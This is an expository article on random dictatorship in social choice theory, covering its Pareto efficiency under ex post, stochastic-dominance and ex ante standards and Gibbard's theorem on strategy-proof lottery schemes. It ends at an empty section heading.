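# Random dictatorship: choosing for a group by lot, judged by Pareto efficiency and rationality

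## Choosing for a group by drawing one member's favourite

Under random dictatorship, a group draws one member by lot and adopts the option that member likes best. Social choice theorists, who study how the preferences of several people can produce a single decision, disagree about the rule's merits. It gives everyone some chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying about what they want. But the outcome depends on luck, and the draw can pass over a compromise that every member would have preferred to the gamble. Much of the literature is about whether the rule is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change would benefit one member without harming another. Another question is whether a group that chooses this way can count as rational.

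### Ann, Bob and the planner

Suppose a planner must choose one of three options, a, b or c, for Ann and Bob together. Ann likes a best, then c, then b. Bob likes b best, then c, then a. To be fair, the planner wants a choice that does not depend on which person holds which ranking (anonymity) or on what the options are called (neutrality).

If a rule that involves no chance picks a, then by anonymity it must still pick a when Ann and Bob trade rankings. But trading rankings gives the same result as leaving the people alone and exchanging the names a and b, so by neutrality the rule must now pick b, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out b. Only c remains possible, because exchanging the names a and b leaves c where it was.

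So a planner who refuses to use chance has to choose c, however little Ann and Bob like it. If c is unavailable, no rule that avoids chance is both anonymous and neutral. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017), a survey of the field, opens with this case of two people who have opposite preferences over two options. A fair coin between a and b meets both conditions, because each favourite still has a probability of one half if we swap the two people's rankings or the names of the two options.

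### The rule as a formula

An *option* is one of the mutually exclusive things the group could choose, and a *menu* is the set of options available on a given occasion. A *profile* lists every member's ranking of the options. For the moment, rankings contain no ties. A *lottery* assigns each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Choosing option *a* for certain is the lottery that gives *a* probability one. A *decision scheme* is a rule that assigns every profile a lottery over a fixed menu. The term comes from Gibbard (1977), *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*.

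Random dictatorship is the decision scheme that works as follows. Give each member i a weight wᵢ, zero or more, so that the weights add up to one. The weight is the member's chance of coming up in the draw. The probability of an option x is then

p(x) = the sum of wᵢ over all members i who rank x first.

The weights do not depend on the members' rankings. If the weights are all equal, the scheme is *uniform* random dictatorship, and if they may differ, it is *weighted*. In the uniform case, the formula gives x probability k/n when k of the n members rank x first.

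One of Brandt's examples has five members. Three rank a first, b second and c third, and two rank b first, c second and a third. Uniform random dictatorship chooses a with probability 3/5, b with probability 2/5 and c with probability 0. If one of b's two supporters had a weight of 1/2 and the other four members 1/8 each, the probabilities would be 3/8 for a and 5/8 for b. Only first places count in either version. All five members rank b first or second, but the second places don't raise b's probability, and the three supporters of a could swap b and c without changing the lottery.

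Judging whether a person likes a lottery takes more than their ranking of the options. The usual tool is *expected utility*. Each person assigns a number u(x) to every option x, and the value of a lottery p to that person is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all options, where p(x) is the probability of x. The numbers represent the person's preferences over gambles. If Ann assigns 1 to a, 0 to b and 0.9 to c, she prefers c for certain to any gamble between a and b that offers less than a 90 per cent chance of a.

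*Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) gives an example with rankings like Ann's and Bob's, in which each person values their favourite at 1, the compromise c at 0.9 and the other's favourite at 0. The coin toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so both would be better off with c. If c were worth only 0.1 to each, their rankings would be the same, but both would prefer the coin toss. Random dictatorship tosses the coin in both cases because it does not take into account how strongly people prefer one option to another. How serious a failure the first case is depends on which of several Pareto standards for lotteries one adopts.

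### Majorities that run in a circle

A group of three can lack even the compromise that Ann and Bob had. Suppose the first member ranks the options a, b, c, the second b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. If they vote on two options at a time, a beats b by two to one, with the votes of the first and third members. In the same way, the first and second members choose b over c, and the second and third choose c over a. The majority preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to one of the others.

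This is Condorcet's paradox. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote, and here there is none. Whichever option the group selects, two of its three members would both prefer the same other option. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a produces the same three rankings, held by different people. A rule that is anonymous and neutral must therefore give each option a probability of one third, as uniform random dictatorship does. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue on grounds of fairness that drawing among the members' favourites is the natural way to settle such a cycle.

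Two theorems limit the search for a better method than majority voting. The first, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1950, concerns procedures that turn every profile over three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. No such procedure can meet three demands at once: respect every unanimous preference, rank any two options solely by how members rank those two, and avoid giving one member the power to impose every preference on the group. Pairwise majority voting meets all three but can fail to produce a consistent ranking, as the circle shows.

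The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers methods that select a single option from ranked ballots without using chance. If such a method can select at least three different options, either it has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among those options, or it sometimes rewards a voter for submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the theorem independently. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) states the result for all significant voting systems in which chance plays no role.

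The circular profile also illustrates this theorem. Suppose the group elects any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise uses a fixed fallback rule. If the fallback picks a on this profile, the second member, who ranks a last, can move c to the top of the ballot. Then c has two first places out of three and wins, so that member gets their second choice instead of their third. If the fallback picks b or c, the member who ranks that option last can do the same. Brandt calls the absence of a Condorcet winner the root cause of both theorems.

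Both results are about methods without chance, and lotteries offered a way around them. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, describes chance as a natural escape route from the second theorem. A more modest reason to take lotteries seriously was that ordinary elections already contain them. Most familiar voting rules can end in a tie, and officials commonly break ties by lot. In 1973 Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a voter can manipulate a rule that allows ties until we know how ties are broken. If they are broken by lot, the ballots determine a lottery.

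### What the name gets wrong

"Dictatorship" suggests a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, an identifiable person who prevails whatever the others want. Under uniform random dictatorship, nobody has that power before the draw. In a group of a hundred, each member has a one in a hundred chance of deciding, so an option that sixty of them rank first has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen. The name is literally accurate only when the draw is weighted and one member has all the weight. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey describe the difference as one of fairness, since an ordinary dictatorship ignores everyone but one person, while the random version gives each person a chance of having their preferences respected. This can matter a good deal to a minority, because under majority rule forty people out of a hundred may never get their way.

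Zeckhauser used the name because the voter whose ballot is drawn does dictate the outcome. If one member in a hundred ranks an option first and the other ninety-nine rank it last, it has a one per cent chance of winning, and the ninety-nine have no recourse if it does. Gibbard's 1977 paper lists the rule among its "unattractive" examples. How much this matters depends on what is at stake. Zeckhauser thought it might be perfectly acceptable for a single, limited decision to cater heavily to one person or group, but much less so for a momentous decision that settles everything at once. A group that decides often can also spread the risk, because everybody gets a turn over many draws.

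A lottery is formally a set of shares that add up to one, and Brandt notes that these can be shares of time or of a budget instead of probabilities. Ann and Bob could take turns, with a on half of the days and b on the other half. The five-member group could spend three fifths of its money on a and two fifths on b. Nobody then has to live with an unlucky draw. However, expected utility carries over to shares only if half of an option is worth half as much as the whole, which is not true of a bridge, for example.

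Legislatures are an intermediate case. Zeckhauser called strict proportional representation the closest, though still imperfect, legislative counterpart of the rule, since it gives parties seats in the same proportions as the draw would give them chances of winning. In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, Amar (1984) described a thought experiment that uses the draw itself. Citizens vote in local districts much as they do now, but one randomly drawn ballot decides who wins each seat. With many districts the luck partly evens out, and a party with 30 per cent of the vote in every district can expect about 30 per cent of the seats.

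### From the 101 Club to Gibbard's hat

Filling offices by lot goes back to ancient Athens, but there the lot picked the official directly. Formal work on votes that end in lotteries began with Zeckhauser (1969). *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* examines what happens when lotteries can be candidates in an ordinary majority vote. It does not cover random dictatorship.

Its main example is the 101 Club, which must pick one entertainment for all its members. Fifty want football, fifty want ballet and one wants a musical. The football and ballet fans each find the musical only slightly better than the other group's favourite. In pairwise votes, the musical beats both football and ballet by 51 to 50, but a fifty-fifty lottery between football and ballet would beat the musical by 100 to 1.

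Majority voting can still go in a circle when the lottery is a candidate. If the lover of musicals prefers football to ballet, football beats the lottery by 51 to 50, the musical beats football, and the lottery beats the musical. Zeckhauser showed that whenever a lottery can defeat the option that wins among the certain ones, something else can defeat the lottery. *A Note on Zeckhauser's "Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives"* (Shepsle, 1970) took up the case of the paradox of voting in the same journal a year later. Random dictatorship doesn't require a vote between lotteries. In this club, it would give football and ballet a 50/101 chance each and the musical a 1/101 chance.

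The rule entered the literature in two papers in 1973. Gibbard discussed it in the article where he proved the theorem on voting without chance. Zeckhauser, in his paper, described what he called the "random dictator system", in which voters each write a name on a ballot, the ballots go into a revolving drum, and the name on the ballot drawn wins. He added that drawing a voter first and then asking that voter to choose would make no difference.

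Gibbard did not claim to have invented random dictatorship in his 1977 paper, although some encyclopedia entries date the scheme to it. When he introduced the scheme, he referred readers to specific pages of his own earlier article and of Zeckhauser's, and he credited Zeckhauser with opening up the study of voting with lotteries. The paper's new contribution was a proof of how few schemes, with or without chance, leave voters no reason to misreport their rankings.

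## Three standards of Pareto efficiency for lotteries

When no lottery is involved, one option *dominates* another if everyone ranks it higher, and a group should not pick an option that another available one dominates. Lotteries complicate this test in two ways. The group can judge a lottery before the draw, when Ann and Bob both still have a chance, or after it, when one of them has won. And a planner who knows only how people rank the options often can't tell which of two lotteries a person would prefer. Social choice theorists use three standards, called ex post efficiency, SD-efficiency and ex ante efficiency, and each is stricter than the one before. When rankings contain no ties, random dictatorship always meets ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency, but it can fail ex ante efficiency.

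### Efficiency after the draw

A lottery is *ex post efficient* if it gives probability zero to every option that another available option dominates. "Ex post" means after the draw. Whichever option is drawn, there is no other available option that the whole group would have preferred.

In the earlier example, three of the five members rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, so all five prefer b to c. Drawing one of the three options at random would select c a third of the time, so that lottery is not ex post efficient. Random dictatorship never selects c, because it always selects the favourite of the person drawn. For the same reason, it never selects any option that the whole group ranks below another. Lederer treats ex post efficiency as a kind of decisiveness, because it forbids randomising over options that the group unanimously ranks below another. Ex post efficiency also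 implies that an option everyone ranks first must win for certain.

This standard is weak because it restricts which options can come up but not how likely they are. None of Ann and Bob's three options dominates another, so every lottery over a, b and c is ex post efficient, including a fair coin, c for certain and a 99 per cent chance of a.

### Comparing lotteries by rankings alone

A stricter standard has to compare whole lotteries, and a person's ranking of the options is sometimes enough to tell which lottery they prefer. Someone who ranks the options a, b, c will prefer a lottery with 2/3 on a and 1/3 on c to one with 1/3 on each, because the only difference is that a third of the probability has moved from b up to a. But the ranking doesn't show whether they prefer 2/3 on a and 1/3 on c to b for certain. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random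 Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, use these two comparisons to illustrate *stochastic dominance*.

Suppose a person ranks m options from best to worst. Let Pₖ be the probability that lottery p yields one of the k best, and let Qₖ be the same probability for lottery q. Lottery q stochastically dominates p for this person if Qₖ is at least as large as Pₖ for every k from 1 to m. In other words, q is at least as likely as p to give the person their top option, one of their top two, and so on down the list.

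The definition is useful because of how it relates to expected utility. The expected utility of p is equal to

u(xₘ) + P₁ × [u(x₁) − u(x₂)] + P₂ × [u(x₂) − u(x₃)] + … + Pₘ₋₁ × [u(xₘ₋₁) − u(xₘ)].

Every bracket is positive, since the person prefers each option to the next. So if q's cumulative probabilities are at least as high as p's at every place in the ranking, q has at least as much expected utility as p, whatever the sizes of the gaps. If q's cumulative probability is lower at even one place, a large enough gap there gives p the higher expected utility. Therefore, q stochastically dominates p exactly when q has at least as much expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the ranking.

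This relation is hard to satisfy, so many pairs of lotteries are incomparable. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025) compares an equal chance of a, b and c with b for certain. If c is worth 0 and a is worth 1, someone who values b at 0.2 prefers the lottery, which is worth 0.4 to them, while someone who values b at 0.8 prefers b, because the lottery is worth only 0.6 to them.

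A lottery is *SD-efficient* if no other lottery is, by stochastic dominance, at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Every SD-efficient lottery is also ex post efficient, because if a lottery gives some probability to a dominated option, moving that probability to the option that dominates it gives a lottery everyone prefers, whatever their utilities.

The converse fails, and four people with four options are enough to show it. Suppose their rankings are acbd, bdac, adbc and bcad. For any two options, at least one person prefers the first and at least one the second, so no option dominates another and every lottery is ex post efficient. That includes the uniform lottery, with 1/4 on each option. But a and b occupy first and third place in all four rankings, in one order or the other, while c and d occupy second and fourth. The cumulative probabilities are therefore the same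 for all four people:

| Lottery | Top option | Top two | Top three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 on each option | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1/2 on a, 1/2 on b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 on c, 1/2 on d | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The lottery between a and b is at least as good as the uniform lottery in every column and better in two. If a person's utilities from best to worst are u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄, switching from the uniform lottery to this one raises their expected utility by (u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄)/4, which is positive for any utilities that fit the ranking. We can therefore tell that all four people should switch without knowing how strong their preferences are.

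This profile comes from *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022), which also explains how a group might end up with such a bad lottery. Choosing c for certain is SD-efficient, and so is choosing d for certain, because moving any probability to another option would lower somebody's chance of getting one of their top two. If half the group argues for c and half for d, a coin toss between them may seem a natural compromise, even though all four people would be better off tossing the coin between a and b.

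### Why random dictatorship is SD-efficient

In the four-person group, two people rank a first and two rank b first, so uniform random dictatorship produces the better lottery. More generally, when rankings are strict, no lottery dominates the one that random dictatorship produces, and the proof is short.

Let p be the random dictatorship lottery, and suppose that some lottery q is at least as good as p for everyone by stochastic dominance. If p gives an option x a positive probability, some member ranks x first. For that member, the first cumulative probability is the probability of x, so q(x) must be at least p(x). The probabilities of all such options under p add up to one, so q cannot give any of them a higher probability than p does. Hence q is the same lottery as p, and nobody can be better off under it.

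The proof doesn't depend on equal weights, so it also covers weighted random dictatorship. Brandl and colleagues note that it extends to every lottery that randomises only over options somebody uniquely ranks first, even if the probabilities are unrelated to how many people support each option. Uniqueness matters because standard extensions of random dictatorship to people who are indifferent between several favourites can violate SD-efficiency.

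The proof also shows how little SD-efficiency guarantees. A lottery can dominate the coin toss between Ann's favourite, a, and Bob's favourite, b, only if it gives each of these options at least a one-half chance. Choosing c for certain gives them no chance, so it doesn't count as an improvement by this standard, even if Ann and Bob both love c almost as much as their favourites.

### When rankings leave nothing to improve

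Echenique and colleagues worked out when ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency coincide. (They call SD-efficiency "ex-ante efficiency", a term that has a stricter meaning here.) The two standards always coincide for two people with strict rankings. Among the options that no other option dominates, the two people, Ann and Bob, disagree about every pair. Their rankings of these options are therefore exact opposites, and Ann's best k options are Bob's worst k. Any change to the lottery that raises her chance of getting one of her best k also raises his chance of getting one of his worst k, so no change can be better for both by stochastic dominance.

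The same argument works for larger groups if the options lie on a line, such as tax rates from low to high, and preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has an ideal point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The undominated options are those from the leftmost ideal point to the rightmost. The two people with those ideal points rank these options in opposite orders, so switching from one option to another always makes one of them worse off.

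For arbitrary rankings, the standards coincide if there are at most three undominated options, or if there are three people and at most five such options. Aziz and colleagues proved this in 2018 and showed that the limits cannot be relaxed. With four people, the standards can differ when there are four undominated options, as in the profile above, but with three people there must be at least six. Echenique and colleagues build a three-person example from two of Condorcet's circles, with the rankings axbycz, bzcxay and cyazbx. Everyone ranks a, b and c first, third and fifth in some order, and x, y and z second, fourth and sixth, so an equal chance of a, b and c dominates an equal chance of x, y and z.

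Both examples follow a pattern from an old probability puzzle about counting votes. As you read down each of the four rankings, you have always seen at least as many of a and b as of c and d. Echenique and colleagues proved that, for strict rankings, ex post efficiency and SD-efficiency differ exactly when some set of undominated options follows such a pattern. In the general version, some options may count more than once.

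Another test for SD-efficiency uses total utility. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) proves the underlying theorem, which generalises Andrew McLennan's result for the assignment of objects. When a planner knows only people's rankings, a lottery is SD-efficient exactly when one can give every person utilities that fit their ranking so that the lottery maximises the group's total expected utility. A lottery over several options can do this only if they all tie for the highest total, in which case every other lottery over the same options does too. SD-efficiency therefore depends on which options have a positive probability, not on how large the probabilities are. If the uniform lottery over all undominated options is SD-efficient, so is every ex post efficient lottery.

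The four-person profile cannot pass, because the totals of the four options can never all be equal. Each person ranks one of a and b first and the other third, so their utilities for a and b add up to more than their utilities for c and d.

### What rankings cannot settle

Ann and Bob are choosing among options a, b and c, which lie on a line with c in the middle, so every lottery over them is both ex post efficient and SD-efficient. To tell good lotteries from bad ones here, we need to know Ann's and Bob's utilities. A lottery is *ex ante* (before the draw) *efficient* if no other lottery gives everyone higher expected utility, given people's actual utilities.

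With strict rankings, ex ante efficiency implies SD-efficiency. If p is not SD-efficient, some other lottery q is at least as good for everyone by stochastic dominance, and for each person at least one cumulative probability is higher under q. By the formula for expected utility, everyone's expected utility is then strictly higher under q, so p is not ex ante efficient.

The converse fails when Ann and Bob both like the compromise, c. If c is worth 0.8 to each, on the same scale as before (1 for their own favourite, 0 for the other's), both prefer it to the coin toss, which is worth 0.5. The coin toss is therefore not ex ante efficient, although it is SD-efficient.

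If c is worth only 0.3 to each, both prefer the coin toss to c for certain, so choosing c for certain is ex ante inefficient. The coin toss is now ex ante efficient. The two utilities add up to 1 if a or b is chosen and to 0.6 if c is, so no lottery can give one person more than 0.5 without giving the other less.

A rule that uses only rankings must return the same lottery in both cases. If c is worth 0.8, any lottery with some chance of a and some chance of b fails, because Ann and Bob would both gain if the planner moved equal amounts of probability from a and b to c. If c is worth 0.3, any lottery with some chance of c fails, because both would gain if the planner moved that probability to a and b in equal amounts. The only lotteries that are ex ante efficient in both cases are a for certain and b for certain. So a planner who knows only the rankings and wants to guarantee ex ante efficiency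 has to let either Ann or Bob decide. Gibbard's impossibility theorem for ex ante efficiency generalises this conflict to all rules under which voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

The problem remains when the weights are unequal. If Ann has a weight of α and Bob has 1 − α, random dictatorship is worth α to her and 1 − α to him. Both prefer c whenever Ann values it at more than α and Bob at more than 1 − α. For example, if Ann wins 90 per cent of the time, both prefer a compromise worth 0.95 to her and 0.2 to Bob. Gibbard's proof uses utilities of this kind for any number of people.

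In *Efficient compromising*, Börgers and Postl (2009) study a couple who disagree about restaurants. One ranks Italian above English above Chinese food, and the other ranks them in reverse. Let s and t be the values, between 0 and 1, that the two assign to the English restaurant. If both people count equally, the English restaurant gives the highest total utility whenever s + t is greater than 1.

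The same condition decides whether a fair coin toss is ex ante efficient, even if one of the two dislikes the compromise. Suppose Ann values c at 0.9 and Bob at only 0.2, so Bob prefers the coin toss to c. A lottery with 7.5 per cent on a, 42.5 per cent on b and 50 per cent on c is worth 0.525 to each of them, while the coin toss is worth 0.5. Ann gives up most of her chance of a for a good chance of c, and Bob gives up only a little of his chance of b. If s + t is at most 1, no such bargain exists, because no lottery can raise the sum of their expected utilities above 1.

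### What the planner knows

Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, argue that economists have adopted SD-efficiency without much thought about what it means for people with definite preferences over lotteries. By the theorem on total utility, an SD-efficient lottery is Pareto efficient for *some* utilities that fit the rankings, but these may not be the utilities people actually have. Heo and colleagues therefore call the standard "ambiguous" efficiency and propose "unambiguous" efficiency, which requires a lottery to be efficient for *all* fitting utilities. They trace the stricter idea, in voting, to Gibbard.

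They study the allocation of objects, where everyone receives something different. In one example, three people all prefer object a to b and b to c. Person 1 gets a or c with probability 1/2 each, and the other two each get b with probability 1/2 and a or c with probability 1/4 each. This is SD-efficient. But suppose b is worth 0.9 to person 1 and 0.1 to the others, on a scale from 0 for c to 1 for a. Giving b to person 1 and letting the others toss a coin for a raises person 1's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of the others from 0.3 to 0.5. Nobody's old and new lotteries are comparable by stochastic dominance, so SD-efficiency does not rule out the original allocation.

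This criticism seems right. A planner tells Ann and Bob little by calling their coin toss "efficient" because it would have been efficient had they liked c less. But unambiguous efficiency is hard to accept as a replacement, because in Ann and Bob's case only a for certain and b for certain meet it, and choosing either means giving up fairness altogether.

Requiring efficiency for all utilities that fit people's rankings has a similar drawback in the allocation of objects, where it conflicts sharply with equal treatment. If n people rank n objects identically, a planner who sees only rankings and treats equals equally must give everyone a 1/n chance of each object. Heo and colleagues construct utilities for which trades could then raise one person's utility from about 2/n to nearly 1, on a scale from 0 for their worst object to 1 for their best, without harming anyone else.

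A planner may know more than people's rankings but less than their exact utilities. Carroll's theorem also applies if the planner knows that each person's utilities lie in some set of plausible ones, provided the set is convex and, roughly speaking, does not include its own boundary. Any lottery that no other lottery is guaranteed to improve on is then Pareto efficient for some plausible utilities. For example, the planner might have seen people choose between a few lotteries. If Ann and Bob have each said that they would take c over a coin toss between a and b, every plausible utility for c is above 0.5. The planner can then rule out the coin toss without knowing whether the utility of c is 0.6 or 0.9.

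One difficulty with asking people for their utilities is that they may gain by lying. Suppose the planner promises to choose c if the reported values for it add up to more than 1, and to toss a coin otherwise. Ann prefers c to the coin if her value for c is above 0.5, so she does best to report 1 if her value is 0.6 and 0 if it is 0.4. Börgers and Postl proved that no rule can always make the efficient choice and also make honest reporting best for each person, if the two people's values are private, independent and can be anything from 0 to 1. They excluded payments of money because couples and voters rarely compensate each other in cash. Their calculations suggest that the best honest rules lose surprisingly little efficiency.

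People may also not know the numbers. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* mentions a common view that these numbers are arbitrary or unrealistic to ask for in social choice. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, found that if people may be unsure how strongly they prefer one option to another, a planner who wants a very robust procedure can be justified in asking only for rankings.

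That justifies using rankings as ballots, but not treating SD-efficiency as the only standard of efficiency. A planner should not choose a lottery that fails SD-efficiency, since she can find a better one for everybody from the rankings alone. If a lottery passes, she knows only that she can't find such an improvement from the rankings. When she knows more than the rankings, as she often will about a small group or a familiar kind of decision, she should use that knowledge to aim for ex ante efficiency.

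### Agreement before the draw and after it

Even a planner who knows everyone's utilities can question whether expected utility before the draw should matter. After the draw, the group lives with an option, not a lottery. If the coin gives Ann her favourite, Bob gets 0, but any change, including a move to c, would then harm Ann.

Stability is a practical reason to judge a lottery before the draw. Echenique and colleagues observe that people might be expected to replace a procedure if they could set up another that they all prefer. When c is worth 0.8 to both Ann and Bob, they both have good reason to call off the toss and choose c, but after the toss the winner would refuse. Ex ante efficiency rules out this toss because everyone would rather replace it, whereas ex post efficiency only rules out results that everyone would rather replace.

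The opposite case comes from people who care about how the worst-off person ends up. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the principle that a planner should always choose what gives each person higher expected value. They discuss choices where one policy gives everyone somewhat better prospects but leaves the unlucky much worse off. Their real-world example is a decision about mammograms that the US Preventive Services Task Force faced in 2009.

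The argument applies to Ann and Bob when c is worth 0.3 to each. Both prefer the coin toss, which is worth 0.5 to each. But if the planner knew that the coin would land on a, she would be choosing between a, worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and c, worth 0.3 to each. She would pick c if she cared enough about the worse-off person. She would also pick c if she knew that the coin would land on b. Since she would choose c either way, according to the argument, she should choose it without knowing how the coin will land.

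The obvious objection is that this overrides two people who agree. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that one could dispute the Pareto criterion only "on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want", although he was discussing the compensation principle, not lotteries. Ann and Bob know the odds, and each accepts the risk of losing for the chance of winning. If the planner forces c on them, she protects the eventual loser from a gamble they wanted to take. That seems hard to defend for a choice of restaurant, but it is easier to defend when the loss would be severe or when the people affected never agreed to the draw.

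This dispute affects only weak compromises. When c is worth 0.8 to both people, it gives each better prospects before the draw than the coin does, and it leaves the worse-off person with 0.8 instead of 0 afterwards.

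## Honest ballots and Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem

Efficiency depends on people's true rankings, but a planner sees only the rankings they submit. If some people misreport theirs, a lottery that is efficient according to the submitted rankings can be worse for everyone than another lottery. Random dictatorship avoids this problem because nobody can gain by lying. In 1977 Gibbard proved that every scheme with this property is a mixture of two simple types of scheme. A corollary, which he credited to Hugo Sonnenschein, is that with three or more options, random dictatorships are the only such schemes that are also ex post efficient.

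### Honesty under a lottery

A decision scheme is *strategy-proof* if no member can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking. This must hold whatever the others submit and for all utilities that fit the member's true ranking. The definition covers all such utilities because ballots contain only rankings.

Lederer illustrates this with Condorcet's circle of three members, the first of whom ranks the options a, b, c. Suppose a scheme gives each option a probability of 1/3 here but selects b for certain if the first member switches a and b. The first member values a at 3 and c at 0. If b is worth 1 to this member, honesty yields an expected value of 4/3 and the lie yields 1. If b is worth 2, honesty yields 5/3 and the lie yields 2, so the scheme is not strategy-proof. The true ranking is the same in both cases, so the planner cannot tell a member who would lie from one who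 would not.

A scheme is strategy-proof in terms of stochastic dominance if a member's honest ballot always gives a lottery that dominates every lottery the member could get with a false ballot.

Under random dictatorship, a member never does better by lying than by voting honestly. Suppose member i has weight wᵢ and likes x best. If i puts y first instead, a probability of wᵢ moves from x to y, and i's expected utility falls by wᵢ × [u(x) − u(y)], whatever the others do. Rearranging the lower places has no effect, so members have no reason to take care over anything but their first place.

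### Three ways to use a hat

Gibbard gave three examples of strategy-proof schemes. In uniform random dictatorship, the group draws one ballot from a hat to make the choice. In the *random-pair scheme*, the group draws the names of two options from a hat and uses the ballots to decide between them by majority vote. In the third scheme, the group tosses a coin to choose between these two procedures.

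The random-pair scheme is strategy-proof because a false ballot matters only if it reverses the member's true preference between the two options drawn, and then it can only swing the vote towards the option the member likes less. Tossing a coin to choose between the two procedures is also strategy-proof, since a lie that cannot help under either procedure cannot help on average.

In the earlier group where three people rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, the random-pair scheme selects a with probability 2/3, slightly more often than random dictatorship does, and b with probability 1/3. The two methods differ more when all five people rank the options a, b, c. Random dictatorship then always selects a, but the random-pair scheme selects b whenever b and c are drawn from the hat, which happens a third of the time, so it is not ex post efficient.

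Zeckhauser concluded in 1973 that only variants of random dictatorship would elicit honest rankings. The variant he described puts several ballots in the drum for each voter's first choice, fewer for the second and fewer still for the third. Gibbard pointed out that the random-pair scheme is a counterexample if "variants" means systems of this form.

A scheme is *unilateral* if only one member's ballot can affect the lottery, and *duple* if only two fixed options can ever win. A dictatorship is unilateral, and a majority vote between two fixed options is duple. The blog post *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) gives two less familiar examples, both strategy-proof. The unilateral one picks at random among one fixed voter's top k options. The duple one chooses between two fixed candidates, each with probability equal to the share of voters who prefer that candidate.

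Gibbard's theorem is that every strategy-proof decision scheme is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. A group can therefore carry out any strategy-proof scheme by drawing a unilateral or duple scheme, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots, and then applying it. The converse needs a further condition, because some unilateral and duple schemes reward lying, such as one that always selects a certain member's last choice.

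### How the proof works

The proof examines what happens when one member *switches* two neighbouring options on their ballot, moving y from just below x to just above it. Under a strategy-proof scheme, this can move probability from x to y but never from y to x, and it leaves the probability of every other option unchanged.

To see why, take any group of options at the top of the member's ranking that includes both x and y or neither. The switch leaves the same options at the top. If their total probability were higher on one of the two ballots, a member who valued everything in the group at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0 would submit that ballot even if it was false. The total must therefore be the same on both ballots. Since this holds for every such group, each option other than x and y keeps its probability, and y gains what x loses. x cannot gain from being moved down, because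 a member who preferred x to y would then move it down on purpose.

These conditions are also sufficient for strategy-proofness. A member can turn a true ranking into any false one through a series of switches that each lift a worse option over a better one. Each switch either moves probability from the better option to the worse one or has no effect.

How much probability moves from x to y may depend on the other members' ballots, but only on how they rank x against y. Suppose another member switches a different pair. At least one of x and y is not in that pair; say it is y. The other member's switch cannot change y's probability, either before or after the first member switches x and y, so y's gain stays the same.

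Gibbard then shows that the amount is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the member's own ranking and one that depends only on how everyone ranks x against y. Instead of switching x and y directly, the member could move both to the bottom of the ballot, switch them there and move them back up in the new order. If the other members' ballots change only in how they rank x against y, every step except the switch at the bottom has the same effect as before, because it involves some third option. Any difference must come from the switch at the bottom, where the order of the options above x and y is irrelevant, so the difference depends only on the rankings of x against y.

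Gibbard's coin-toss example contains both terms. If there are five members and three options, a member who switches their first and second choices always moves a probability of 1/10 from the old first choice to the new one. This is because the group uses random dictatorship half the time and then draws that member's ballot one time in five. If the member's vote also decides the majority between these two options, another 1/6 moves, because the group uses the random-pair scheme half the time and then draws that pair one time in three.

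In the last step, Gibbard turns these effects into schemes. For each member, he collects the smallest effect that each switch can have, whatever the others submit, into a unilateral scheme. The rest of each effect depends only on how the members rank the two options involved, so he puts it into duple schemes, one for each pair. Because he starts from the smallest effects, no probability is negative. Any probability that the ballots never influence also counts as unilateral.

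### Sonnenschein's corollary

Suppose there are at least three options and a scheme is both strategy-proof and ex post efficient. By the theorem, it is a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes, each with a positive weight.

None of them can be duple. Suppose one were, with x and y as the only possible winners, and let z be a third option. If everyone ranks z above both x and y, ex post efficiency requires x and y to have probability zero. But the duple scheme always chooses x or y, so at least one of them has positive probability, a contradiction.

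Each remaining scheme depends on only one member's ballot. Suppose one of them depends on member k's ballot, and k ranks x above y. If everyone else also ranks x above y, ex post efficiency requires that y have probability zero, so every scheme in the mixture must give y probability zero. Since k's scheme does not depend on the other ballots, it gives y probability zero whenever k submits this ballot, however the others vote. The same is true of every option that k ranks below another, so only k's favourite can win, and k is a dictator in this scheme.

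The scheme is therefore a mixture of dictatorships with fixed weights, which is random dictatorship. If it must also be anonymous, the weights are equal. John Duggan published a geometric proof of this result in 1996, and Shasikanta Nandeibam gave another proof in *An alternative proof of Gibbard's random dictatorship result*.

The proof needs only *unanimity*, a condition weaker than ex post efficiency under which an option wins for certain when everyone ranks it first. If everyone ranks z first, z must win for certain, so the mixture cannot include a rule that chooses only between x and y. If everyone ranks x first, each unilateral rule in the mixture must select x. Because such a rule depends on only one member's ballot, it must select x whenever that member ranks x first. Unanimity is hard to reject, so anyone who wants to avoid random dictatorship has to look at the other premises. The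 theorem also needs at least three options, because with only two, majority voting is strategy-proof and efficient.

### Why ex ante efficiency leaves one dictator

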